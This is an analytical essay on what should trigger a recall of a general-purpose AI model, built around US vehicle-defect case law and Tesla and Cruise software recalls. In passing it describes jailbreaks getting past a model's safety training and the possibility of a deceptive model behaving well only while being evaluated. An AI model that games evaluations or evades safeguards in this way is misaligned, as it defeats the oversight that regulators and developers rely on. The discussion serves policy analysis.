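# What counts as a recallable defect in a general-purpose AI model

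## What a recall trigger has to settle

A recall takes a product already in use out of service or repairs it in place. A company can recall its own product voluntarily. A government can also force a recall, but only after making a finding that the law specifies in advance, known as the trigger, such as that the product has a certain kind of fault or endangers people to a certain degree. Makers of cars and consumer goods have long worked under such triggers. For general-purpose AI models they are new, and some exist only as proposals. The issue became practical in June 2026, when a US order took two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline.

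### The model and what surrounds it

A general-purpose AI model is a model trained on broad data that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The EU AI Act's definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is similar and excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "foundation model" for much the same thing.

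The core of a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and inspecting them can't yet reveal everything the model will do.

A model's safeguards are the measures that keep it from giving dangerous help. Some are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model further to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as a classifier that checks each request or answer and blocks the dangerous ones. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections* that training a model to refuse steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. Users can still reach that ability with a jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets past the safeguards. A jailbreak is narrow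 if it unlocks a single behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), users found ways past the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release.

The outermost layer is the product. Under *Recital 97* in the preamble to the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A chatbot is an AI system. An AI agent, a program in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions, typically is too. In its guidance, the European Commission treats the agent's interface as the component that makes it a system.

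A fault can lie in any of these layers. It lies in the weights if the model learned habits that work in training but fail in new situations. A classifier may miss dangerous requests in a language its designers hardly tested. A bank may connect an ordinary model to customers' accounts and forget to add a confirmation step. Sometimes it is hard to call anything a fault. O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe an imaginary company that, after a long period of safe use, raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour. Home-made agents that used to stall after a few minutes now run without a break, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The weights have not changed, so the company restores the old limit for most customers, tracks down the culprits and lifts the limit again some months later. An authority that could only declare "the model" defective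 would have had no good way to order the company to restore the limit.

### Recall, withdrawal, suspension and restriction

For ordinary goods, the European Union's general law on policing the product market, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), distinguishes a recall, which aims to get a product back from the people who have it, from a withdrawal, which stops it in the supply chain before it reaches them. Neither idea neatly fits a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls and which users reach over the internet through a chat window or an API (application programming interface, the channel other companies' software uses to send requests to the model). Users of a hosted model have nothing to send back, so the AI Act's definition of recall also covers taking a system out of service and disabling its use.

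| Measure | For a toaster | For a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Buyers return it, or the maker repairs it in their homes | The developer switches the model off for its present users, or changes it |
| Withdrawal | Shops stop selling it | The developer takes on no new customers and supplies no new products |
| Suspension | Sale and use stop until the maker has a fix | The model goes offline until the developer meets a stated condition |
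| Restriction | Shops may sell it only with a guard fitted | The model stays online, with limits on who may use it, for what, or with which safeguards |

The last row covers many different measures. O'Brien and colleagues list, among others, blocking particular users, serving only an approved list of users, capping the number of prompts, filtering outputs, forbidding high-stakes applications and cutting the model off from outside tools. A developer can combine these and apply most of them quickly.

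Shutting a model down is equally easy but can be much more disruptive. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for many users to depend on it. But suddenly withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses have built on can break their applications and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. This suggests that a law needs more than one trigger, with a lower bar for restricting a model than for shutting it down completely.

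All of this assumes that the developer still controls access. Once a developer publishes the weights for download, other people have copies on their own machines. The developer can withdraw the model by taking down the download page, but can hardly recall those copies. O'Brien and colleagues leave openly released models out of their framework because they consider restrictions on them "largely unenforceable".

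The AI Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for models. The amended text of 2026, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, does not change this.

### A recall and a lawsuit

Courts have a long history of interpreting the word "defect", but not all of it applies to recalls. In a product liability suit, someone who has already been harmed seeks compensation, and the product may well stay on sale even if they win. A regulator with recall power acts for the public, can act before anyone is injured, and changes who can use the product from then on.

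US liability law knows three kinds of defect, which the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law carry much weight with judges, set out in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The wording is in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter for law students:

- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was.
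- It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and doing without that alternative leaves the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have done the same, and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe.

The first of these, the manufacturing defect, is hard to apply to a hosted model, because its users typically share one set of weights and there is no single bad unit. If the "intended design" were whatever behaviour the developer was aiming at, every harmful answer the developer had tried to prevent would count as a manufacturing defect, and no model on the market would be free of them. A Texas case in the same chapter shows why a specification matters. The rear axle of a Ford pickup truck came apart, the driver blamed a manufacturing defect, and a jury awarded him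 $215,380. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial because the trial judge had never asked the jury whether the part deviated from Ford's specifications. In Texas, a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect. Someone suing over a model's bad answer could easily show a malfunction but would have trouble producing a specification that the model deviated from.

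The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely benefits from a presumption, which the company may rebut. A court that assesses whether a product is defective must also take any recall of it into account, so a developer has a reason to contest the finding behind a recall order even if it would accept the order itself.

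### Six questions

Whoever drafts a trigger has to answer the following questions, or leave them for an agency or a court to answer later.

1. *What object does the authority judge?* It could be the bare weights, the model together with its safeguards, or the finished product. A model with feeble refusals behind an excellent classifier might pass as a product and fail as a set of weights. The choice matters most if a thief gets hold of the weights, since the classifier stays behind.

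2. *Under what use?* Few products are safe under every use, so a law has to say which uses count. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers the safety of consumer goods, looks to normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The AI Act has a separate term for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". After the experience with o1 it would be strange to call jailbreaks unforeseeable. Whether a developer should answer for a stranger's deliberate crime is a different question, and foreseeability alone does not decide it.

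3. *Against what comparison?* Danger is usually danger relative to something. The American definition of a design defect compares the product with a better design that the maker could have chosen. The EU's consumer regulation refuses this kind of comparison: the fact that a safer product exists, or that a safer version was feasible, is no ground for calling a product dangerous. For AI models a common yardstick is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. If a model recites a recipe that stands in any chemistry textbook, its marginal risk on that point is close to nil. But much turns on which tools go into the baseline. If rival models count, then each new release raises the baseline for the next one, and a whole industry could become steadily more dangerous without any single model adding much.

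4. *How likely must the harm be, and how severe?* European law treats risk as a combination of the two. That still leaves open whether enough severity can make up for very little probability, which is the typical situation with the worst harms people fear from AI.

5. *Who must prove it?* The authority may have to show that the model is dangerous, or the developer may have to show that it is safe. When the facts are obscure, the side that carries the burden tends to lose. Timing belongs here too, since an order that takes effect at once and allows a challenge afterwards puts the cost of delay on the developer.

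6. *By what evidence?* For ordinary goods European authorities examine documents and, where appropriate, test samples in a laboratory. They also weigh consumer complaints when deciding what to check. A few toasters can stand in for the batch they came from. A few thousand prompts stand in much less well for everything that people will one day type into a general-purpose model, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes the science of evaluating such systems as immature.

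### Three features of AI hazards

These questions are answerable for a toaster or a brake pedal. Three features of AI hazards, all of which may occur in a single model, make the questions harder to answer for AI.

The first is that the hazard may be a capability, meaning that a model working as intended can do something dangerous when someone asks. Anderljung and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers instructed a drug-discovery system (a narrow tool, but the point also applies to general-purpose models) to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. The system had not malfunctioned, because finding poisons draws on the same capability as finding medicines, and an engineer who tried to remove its ability to find poisons would probably make it worse at finding medicines. The ability to find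 weaknesses in software likewise helps both attackers and defenders, and Anderljung and colleagues note that defenders could eventually gain more from it.

The second issue is how to treat rare failures. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives a seriously dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A tester who runs ten thousand conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no such answer. If the public holds ten million conversations with the model each day, the failure occurs about ten times a day. The tester's clean result and the daily incident count are both accurate, so a recall trigger has to specify which one counts.

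Third, a failure may depend on context. Suppose a model writes commands for an industrial pump and gets one wrong. A teacher would correct the mistake in a classroom, but the same commands could injure someone in a plant where an agent passes them straight to the machine. O'Brien and colleagues expect some risks to exist only in settings less confined than a test, such as when a model interacts with other systems or attackers target the infrastructure it runs in. They also raise the possibility that a deceptive model could detect signs of an evaluation and behave well only until it ends. The failure would then depend partly on whether the model is being tested.

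## US vehicle law: a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which Congress passed in 1966, the US government can act against cars with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The terms "defect" and "unreasonable risk" have hardly changed since. General Motors (GM) fought the government in court over their meaning several times in the 1970s and 1980s, and judges had to decide how many failures make a defect, whether misuse by customers counts, and what a comparison with rival cars can prove. Each of these questions also arises with AI models.

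### What the statute requires

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, enforces the law. To order a recall, it must find that a vehicle has a defect and that the defect relates to motor vehicle safety.

The statute barely defines "defect". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the term "includes any defect in performance, construction", a component or material. This definition is circular, as Judge Starr (1988) noted in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*. The statute defines "motor vehicle safety" more fully, as performance that "protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from the vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury. An unreasonable risk of accidents is therefore enough, even if nobody can say how many people the accidents would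 hurt.

A recall can start with the maker or with the agency. A maker that learns of a safety-related defect must notify the government and the owners, even without an order. The U.S. Code requires this notice within a reasonable time after the maker first decides that the defect exists.

If the agency acts before the maker does, it starts by making an initial decision under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. It can base this decision on testing, inspection, investigation, research "or otherwise", so the law doesn't limit it to one kind of evidence. It must send the maker the information behind the decision and publish a notice. It can make a final decision and order a recall only after the maker and the public have had a chance to respond.

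Under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, the maker must then choose to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation, at no charge to the owner. The 1966 Act had required only a warning letter. Congress added the free remedy in 1974 without changing the definitions of "defect" and "motor vehicle safety", so the same finding now costs a maker much more. The change also made recalls work better. According to a Senate report of the time, 75 per cent of owners responded when the maker paid for the repair, compared with 7.6 per cent in one case where GM refused to pay.

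A car can meet every federal safety standard and still be defective. Under the U.S. Code, either a safety-related defect or a failure to comply with a standard is enough for a recall. The federal brake standard in force in the 1980s shows why the law needs both grounds. It specified how quickly a car had to stop but not which wheels should lock first under hard braking. A car that tended to spin could therefore pass the test, but the government could still allege a defect.

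### The wheels case: how many failures make a defect

In the first half of the 1960s GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional three-piece wheel, and some of the wheels broke on the road. After Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, reported an accident with injuries in 1968, the agency investigated and concluded that the wheels were defective. GM blamed the owners, many of whom had overloaded their trucks, often with campers (living quarters that sit on the truck bed). It maintained that the wheel was sound within the limits in the owner's manual. In 1970 the agency ordered GM to notify the owners who had not yet had their wheels replaced. GM refused, and the government sued.

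The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 if it had contacted every owner it knew had reported a failure. The trial judge ruled for the government without a trial because, in his view, a large number of failures was a defect regardless of the cause.

GM appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Leventhal (1975), writing for the court in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, rejected both sides' definitions and held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes use within the maker's limits and misuse the maker could reasonably have foreseen. The definition excludes failures from age and wear, because nobody can make tyres that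 never wear out or bulbs that never burn out at a price people would pay.

By "significant" Leventhal meant more than a trivial number. He declined to fix a figure and listed three considerations:

- the failure rate of the part;
- the failure rates of comparable parts;
- how important the part is to the safe operation of the vehicle.

Leventhal added that the number of failures will normally not be a large percentage of the parts produced. GM had fitted about 810,000 of the wheels, so even the statistician's 1,503 failures come to roughly one wheel in 540. Leventhal still thought the number clearly significant, and GM had never denied that it was. A wheel should last as long as the truck, and when one breaks at speed the driver may crash. The same failure rate in a radio knob would not raise the same concern. Leventhal gave no formula for combining the three considerations, so the agency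 and the courts have to judge each component separately.

The government also did not have to explain why the wheels broke. The Senate's version of the 1966 bill had used "defect" to mean an error in design, manufacture or assembly. The House added the phrase "defect in performance", and Congress adopted it. Leventhal concluded that a part's performance record can prove a defect by itself, without any finding about metallurgy or engineering. In the Texas axle case in the previous section, by contrast, the injured driver had to show that the part deviated from Ford's specifications. Leventhal said explicitly that rules about fault in damages suits do not control a law meant to prevent accidents.

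### Foreseeable misuse

GM mainly argued that a wheel isn't defective if it fails only when owners ignore the instructions. Leventhal replied that Congress cared about how cars perform in the hands of the public, including careless owners. GM's own statements also weakened its argument. One of its lawyers had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and a vice-president had said the wheel was designed to take a reasonable overload of 15 per cent.

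Leventhal therefore separated *ordinary* abuse, which a maker has to allow for, from *gross* abuse, which it does not. Abuse is ordinary if the maker could reasonably expect it, given experience with comparable vehicles and what owners had heard about their own vehicle. Leventhal thought it possible and perhaps probable that a handful of more than 300,000 owners would load their trucks to 12,000 pounds, about twice the rated weight, but that wasn't enough to make such loads legally foreseeable.

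A maker's statements to its customers matter a great deal in judging which uses are foreseeable. The trucks' rated maximum weight, including the load, was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres, but a metal plate fixed to each truck gave the maximum as 7,500. The plate referred owners to a chart in the manual that had no entry for the wheels in question. More than 40 of the 160 owners said they had thought the limit was 7,500 pounds. Dealers had assured many buyers that the trucks could carry large campers, and a 1965 Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper and towing a motorboat. These assurances and the brochure would have made it difficult for GM to call campers an unforeseeable use.

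GM also argued that it had already dealt with the danger by writing to owners in 1969. It warned them against overloading and, in the second letter, offered free new wheels to owners with campers or other special bodies. Leventhal was not satisfied, because GM blamed certain conditions of use and never told owners that the wheels themselves were defective. An owner of a plain truck could easily have concluded that his wheels were fine. A maker can't avoid a recall by warning customers about misuse that its product ought to withstand.

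Leventhal accepted that a defect may exist in one kind of use and not in another. His example was a part used in both police cars and family cars. Police drivers treat their cars more roughly, and if the part fails only under that treatment, recalling the police cars may be enough. The maker must show that the failures come from a distinct type of use.

GM won the appeal, though not on its main argument. The government's own statements described some trucks that owners had loaded far beyond their rating, including one of 9,700 pounds. This raised a genuine question of gross abuse, so GM was entitled to a trial on it.

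### The steering case: unreasonable risk without proof of injury

In the wheels case, everyone agreed that a broken wheel was dangerous. Two years later, the court had to decide what makes a risk unreasonable when there may be few injuries or none. The case concerned the pitman arm, a steering part in 1959 and 1960 model-year Cadillacs. When it breaks, the driver suddenly can't steer.

By the time of the appeal, the parties no longer disputed that the arms were defective. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for those two model years, compared with about 4,500 for the two years before and about 4,400 for the two years after. GM argued that the defect was harmless. In its tests, the load on the arm was 2,237 pounds in normal parking but only 412 pounds in a fast lane change at 70 miles an hour. GM's experts said a cracked arm would therefore snap while the driver was parking or turning slowly,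 well before it became weak enough to fail at speed.

GM also presented a forecast of about one incapacitating injury, one milder injury and a less than 1 per cent chance of a single death over the affected cars' remaining time on the road. The cars had already driven about 24 billion miles, some 96 per cent of all they would ever drive, with no documented injuries. The government called Karen Arbuckle to testify. The arm in her 1960 Cadillac had broken as she turned a corner at 10 to 15 miles an hour, and the car had run diagonally across the oncoming lane, which happened to be empty, to the opposite kerb. The trial judge found GM's forecast more persuasive and ruled for the company.

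In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit reversed the lower court. It relied on three facts that GM had not contradicted: the sixfold sales of replacement arms, the failures of arms while people were driving, and the loss of control that follows such a failure. The court held that these facts together demonstrated an unreasonable risk of accidents. It required no evidence that anyone had been hurt, and GM's forecast of very few future injuries did not change its decision.

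Judge Leventhal, who also sat on this panel, dissented in part. He thought the majority had turned a strong suspicion of danger into a conclusive presumption, and he would have let GM try to prove that the arms broke only where losing the steering did no harm. But he didn't want the agency to wait for casualties. He saw the occasional bad car that every production line turns out as an ordinary danger of driving. If the agency proved a systematic failure in a vital part early in a model's life, when there is little experience on the road, he would have enforced an order "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed".

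Leventhal's criticism of GM's forecast is the most useful part of his opinion. GM based the forecast on its own complaint file. It had accepted about 64 of the 158 reported events as confirmed pitman arm failures, two of which involved minor accidents. It had set aside the events it could not confirm, including about 19 accidents. Sales of replacement arms implied thousands of failures, but GM never tried to show that its 64 were typical. It had known of the unusual failures early on and could have asked its dealers and customers about them, but it relied on a lack of complaints. Leventhal argued that a manufacturer that wants to rely on a good safety record has to compile that record, because it has the means to do so and the government doesn't.

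The majority said it agreed with much of Leventhal's opinion without saying which parts, so his reasoning is influential but not binding. The binding part of the majority's opinion is short and depends on facts that GM did not contradict, so a later court could read it narrowly.

The D.C. Circuit took the same approach to carburettors that leaked petrol and caused engine fires. At least 70 known fires had caused only minor injuries, and GM predicted fewer than one further injury and no deaths. The court still held that engine fires were an unreasonable risk. In both cases the court looked at what happens when the part fails, and a low number of past or expected injuries did not make the risk reasonable.

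Whether a risk is "unreasonable" depends partly on cost. In the wheels case, Leventhal traced the word to the Senate hearings, where it meant a "commonsense" balancing of safety against expense. None of the appeals decisions set a figure for how much added safety justifies a given expense. The balance was not hard to strike in the steering case, because a new pitman arm appeared to be fairly cheap.

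### The X-car case: what a comparison must show

In 1988 the government lost a case against GM over the brakes on its 1980 X-cars, a family of compact models that included the Chevrolet Citation. The government claimed that their rear wheels locked too early under braking. A car is more likely to spin when its rear wheels lock before its front wheels. GM's test drivers had reported the problem before production began, and GM changed several brake parts as it built the cars. GM voluntarily recalled some of them in 1981. A further recall in February 1983 covered 240,000 cars, according to *Department of Transportation's Investigation of Rear Brake Lockup Problems* by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The government still sought a complete recall and a $4 million fine over 1.1 million cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

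The government's case was difficult because no part had broken. Any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery road, and many American cars of the period were designed to lock their rear wheels first because this shortens the stopping distance. So the government had to argue that the X-car's wheels locked *prematurely*, in conditions where a driver wouldn't expect it.

Its evidence came mainly from drivers. Twelve testified in court and 41 more in sworn depositions. All twelve had had more than one spin, and none had experienced anything like it in another car. By early 1985 NHTSA claimed to have over 4,000 complaints it was prepared to classify as probable cases.

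GM responded with test results. Together, GM and NHTSA had examined 302 X-cars, including 71 that had been the subject of complaints, and 528 cars of other models. The X-cars performed as well as the others or better. No test identified an engineering cause or reproduced the spins that drivers had described. The trial judge ruled for GM, and the appeals court upheld the ruling.

Starr, writing for the court, held that the government must show that "the vehicle itself is defective". If the alleged failure also occurs in cars without defects, the agency must prove that the incidents would not have occurred without a defect. The drivers could not establish this because, although they knew that their cars had spun, they could not judge how much the road surface, the tyres or their own braking had contributed. More than 80 per cent of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

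The government also argued that, even if individual drivers couldn't tell what caused a skid, an unusually high number of complaints suggested that the car was the cause. Starr accepted that a difference in complaints between models could support such an inference, but he found that publicity explained this one. In January 1983 NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, without telling them that its test driver was under instructions not to correct the skid. An estimated 53 million people saw the film. In the two weeks after the broadcast, GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding X-cars than in the previous three and a half years. In the sample of complaints that the agency classed as consistent with rear-wheel lock-up, 91 per cent mentioned the bad publicity.

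Starr then looked at the complaints made before the broadcast. GM and NHTSA had received 124 complaints about the 611,651 X-cars that remained in their current form after the two recalls, or roughly one for every 5,000 cars. Older Dodge and Plymouth models had drawn complaints at a slightly higher rate, and NHTSA had closed its investigations of those models without finding a defect.

A comparison therefore has to show that the problem itself occurs more often in the suspect model than in similar vehicles. A higher complaint rate is some evidence of this, but the agency must be able to answer other explanations for it and must compare the model with suitable vehicles. The government objected that most of the other cars in the tests had rear-wheel drive, while the X-car had front-wheel drive. Starr pointed out that the parties had also tested many front-wheel-drive cars, most of which were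 more likely than the X-car to lock their rear wheels first.

The ruling is narrow, because Starr said that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case. He also said that the agency need not supply an engineering explanation, although a judge may count its absence against the agency. When a part has broken, as in the wheels and steering cases, the break is good evidence that something is wrong with the vehicle. An agency that has only a pattern of incidents needs to rule out more alternative causes.

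GM had shown that X-cars were in no more accidents than other cars. NHTSA replied that a rare fault would not show up in such totals, because driver error causes the great majority of accidents. Starr called the arguments on this point substantial but did not decide it. I think NHTSA had the stronger argument, because ordinary variation in how people drive could easily hide a fault that adds one accident to every thousand.

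Comparing a product with its rivals can miss a fault they all share. If most cars lock their rear wheels first, none will look defective by comparison. In 1985, shortly before the X-car trial ended, NHTSA addressed this problem by proposing a new brake standard that would require the front wheels to lock first. A standard can raise the level of a whole industry, while a recall that depends on comparison mostly catches products that fall below that level.

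### Who has to prove what

A maker can contest a recall order by refusing to comply. The government then has to sue in a federal district court, where the judge hears the matter *de novo*, taking new evidence and deciding independently whether a safety-related defect exists. In many other areas of US law, a judge decides only whether the agency acted reasonably on the material before it. In the X-car case, the government sued without having made a final decision, on the ground that GM knew or should have known of a defect and had failed to act.

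The government has to prove its case on a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a defect must be more likely than not. For some issues the courts have made this easier:

| Issue | Who must prove it |
|---|---|
| A significant number of failures | The government |
| Failures that come from the vehicle, when no part has broken | The government, throughout the case |
| Gross misuse or unforeseeable neglect by owners | The maker |
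| An unreasonable risk to safety | The government, though uncontradicted proof that a vital part fails and drivers lose control is enough |

The rule on misuse matters most in practice. In the wheels case, Leventhal recognized that the government could hardly prove that no owner of a broken wheel had ever grossly overloaded the truck. So once the government shows a significant number of failures that age and wear do not explain, the court presumes that they happened in normal use, and the maker must persuade it otherwise.

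The X-car case shows the limit of that presumption. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said the burden of proof shifts to the maker once the government has shown enough failures caused by a defect. He also treated the drivers' evidence as enough to make GM respond. On appeal, Starr did not decide whether that evidence was enough, because either way the government still had to persuade the court that the cars were at fault, and it would lose if the evidence on that point was evenly balanced.

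A maker that litigates and loses may have to pay a fine, which discourages it from going to court just to gain time. Cases can still take years. The X-car trial took 113 days in court, and more than eight years passed between NHTSA's first file on the brakes in November 1979 and the appeal ruling in March 1988. Since 1974 the agency has been able to order a provisional warning to owners while a case is pending, but the maker does not have to pay for repairs until the case is over. By then, few of the cars may be left to repair. GM built 284,456 of the Cadillacs in the steering case, but only about 33,000 were still on the road at the start of 1975, more than two years before the government won its appeal.

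## Recalls of driving software

The government had trouble in the X-car case because no part had broken, and driving software always presents the same difficulty. Developers train much of this software on data instead of writing it rule by rule. When it fails, the car does the wrong thing in a particular situation but may drive normally for thousands of miles before and after. NHTSA applies the same test of defect and unreasonable risk to driving software as to wheels and steering arms. Since 2023, makers have recalled more than two million cars because of problems with this software.

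### The 2016 bulletin

In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) reminded companies that it could order recalls of automated safety technologies, which range from automatic emergency braking to self-driving cars, even before it had written standards for them. The agency usually writes a standard for a new technology only after companies have developed and proven it.

Some commenters on the draft questioned whether software was "motor vehicle equipment", the legal category for parts and accessories. NHTSA answered that it was, and that the category includes code, data and updates installed after the sale. A car that had no defect when it left the factory can therefore become defective through software installed later. A manufacturer can also create a defect by failing to supply secure updates for software that should last as long as the car, if a safety risk results.

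NHTSA took its definition of a defect from the GM cases and extended it. Judge Leventhal had allowed the agency to prove a defect from a record of failures without knowing their cause. NHTSA maintained that it could also prove a software defect without any failures if it knew the cause of the hazard. This approach is most useful for ordinary programming errors, which an engineer can find by reading the code. A trained network may have no faulty line of code, so the agency is more likely to need incidents or tests.

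The agency judged whether a risk was unreasonable by predicting future harm. In general, a defect must be likely to cause more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. For hazards as grave as those in the steering and carburettor cases, a very small number is enough, and nobody needs to have been hurt yet.

NHTSA also expected makers to design for foreseeable misuse, including distraction and error. For example, it wrote that a partly automated driving system may pose an unreasonable risk to safety if it lets drivers hand over control but doesn't account for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take it back. Seven years later, the agency pursued almost exactly this case against Tesla.

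The bulletin is nonbinding guidance, so a manufacturer that disagreed with it could refuse a recall and take the question to court. In the cases below, the manufacturers filed the recalls themselves, so the cases show what NHTSA has asked for and what companies have accepted, but not what a court would uphold.

### Recalls based on a few events

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta) could steer, brake and accelerate on city streets. Despite its name it was a Level 2 system, meaning that the driver had to supervise it constantly and intervene when necessary. In January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about the system's behaviour in four situations and asked the company to file a recall. Tesla listed the four in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the form on which makers report a defect to the agency:

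- driving through certain intersections on a stale yellow light;
- how long the car stood still at certain stop signs, particularly when no one else was around;
- adjusting its speed where the limit changes;
- leaving certain turn-only lanes to carry on straight ahead.

Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta because, in what it called "rare circumstances", the cars might break local traffic laws or customs before some drivers could intervene. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars "out of an abundance of caution" and promised a free over-the-air update. Krisher (2023), in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*, reported that regulators had pressured the company into the recall.

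Tesla said that 100 per cent of the recalled cars had the defect. In the wheels case, by contrast, most owners would never have had a problem. Every car running the same version of the software has the same fault, but cars differ in how often they meet the situation that triggers it. A failure rate per mile is therefore more informative here than one per car.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company backed by GM. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her too. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and, after an initial stop, the car tried to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was, dragging her forward. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described the defect as a fault in the subsystem that detects a collision and chooses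 the response.

Cruise then spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out whether this could happen again. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled units was in a car that drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 35 million miles a year and have such a collision once every three and a half months to three years. A fleet ten times as large, with the same software and the same rate per mile, would have one every ten days to three and a half months.

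This recall started from one collision, and the evidence that it could recur came largely from a computer. Cruise said it took its driverless cars off the road not only because of the risk but also because of a recent decision by the California Department of Motor Vehicles and a wish to improve trust in the cities where it operated. Earlier in 2023, the company had filed another recall after a single collision, because its software could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), it had already installed an update on all the affected cars.

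One crash would probably not be "a significant number of failures" under Leventhal's test, unless the agency could also rely on a known cause, as it proposed in 2016. But a company that can repair its whole fleet by download has little reason to spend years in court contesting a recall. GM fought over the wheels and the X-cars partly because a recall would have been expensive. As repairs become cheaper, companies will accept recalls on less evidence, even under the same legal standard. The low number of incidents behind these filings therefore only weakly supports a power to switch a product off on equally little evidence.

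### Autosteer: a weak safeguard as the defect

Tesla's Autosteer keeps a car in its lane and is meant mainly for motorways. Together with Tesla's cruise control, it makes up Autopilot, another Level 2 system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars equipped with Autosteer, nearly every model it had built with the feature since 2012. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that, in certain circumstances, the warnings and checks intended to keep drivers attentive might be too inconspicuous and too limited to prevent them from misusing the feature. It didn't describe any fault in the steering.

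NHTSA had begun investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency later reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set many aside, including 165 in which another vehicle was at fault and 131 in which it couldn't determine what had happened. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla had hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

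For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19 of those. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's own checks on their attention. This is the most damaging finding for Tesla, because it suggests that the checks didn't measure whether drivers were paying attention.

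Comparing crash rates might have strengthened the case, but NHTSA lacked the data to do so fairly. Tesla's cars automatically report some crashes, mostly those in which an airbag or similar device goes off. Only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag going off, so Tesla's count missed many crashes. Most rival companies relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so their counts weren't comparable with Tesla's. The X-car complaints had a similar weakness, because publicity had inflated their number.

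NHTSA compared Tesla's design with those of its rivals and found Tesla to be an "industry outlier" that combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with one that let them use Autopilot very freely. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also criticized the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Rivals used more modest words such as "assist". In its closing summary, *EA22002 Close Resume*, NHTSA called the difference between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do a "critical safety gap".

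Tesla again did not agree with the analysis and filed the recall to resolve the investigation. At trial, under the X-car ruling, the government would have had to show that the crashes wouldn't have happened without the defect. Inattentive drivers crash ordinary cars every day, and Tesla could have argued that cars with Autopilot attract no more of them than other cars do. NHTSA would have answered with its crash data and the comparison of designs. That is a stronger case than the government had against the X-car, but without a reliable crash rate, NHTSA might still have lost.

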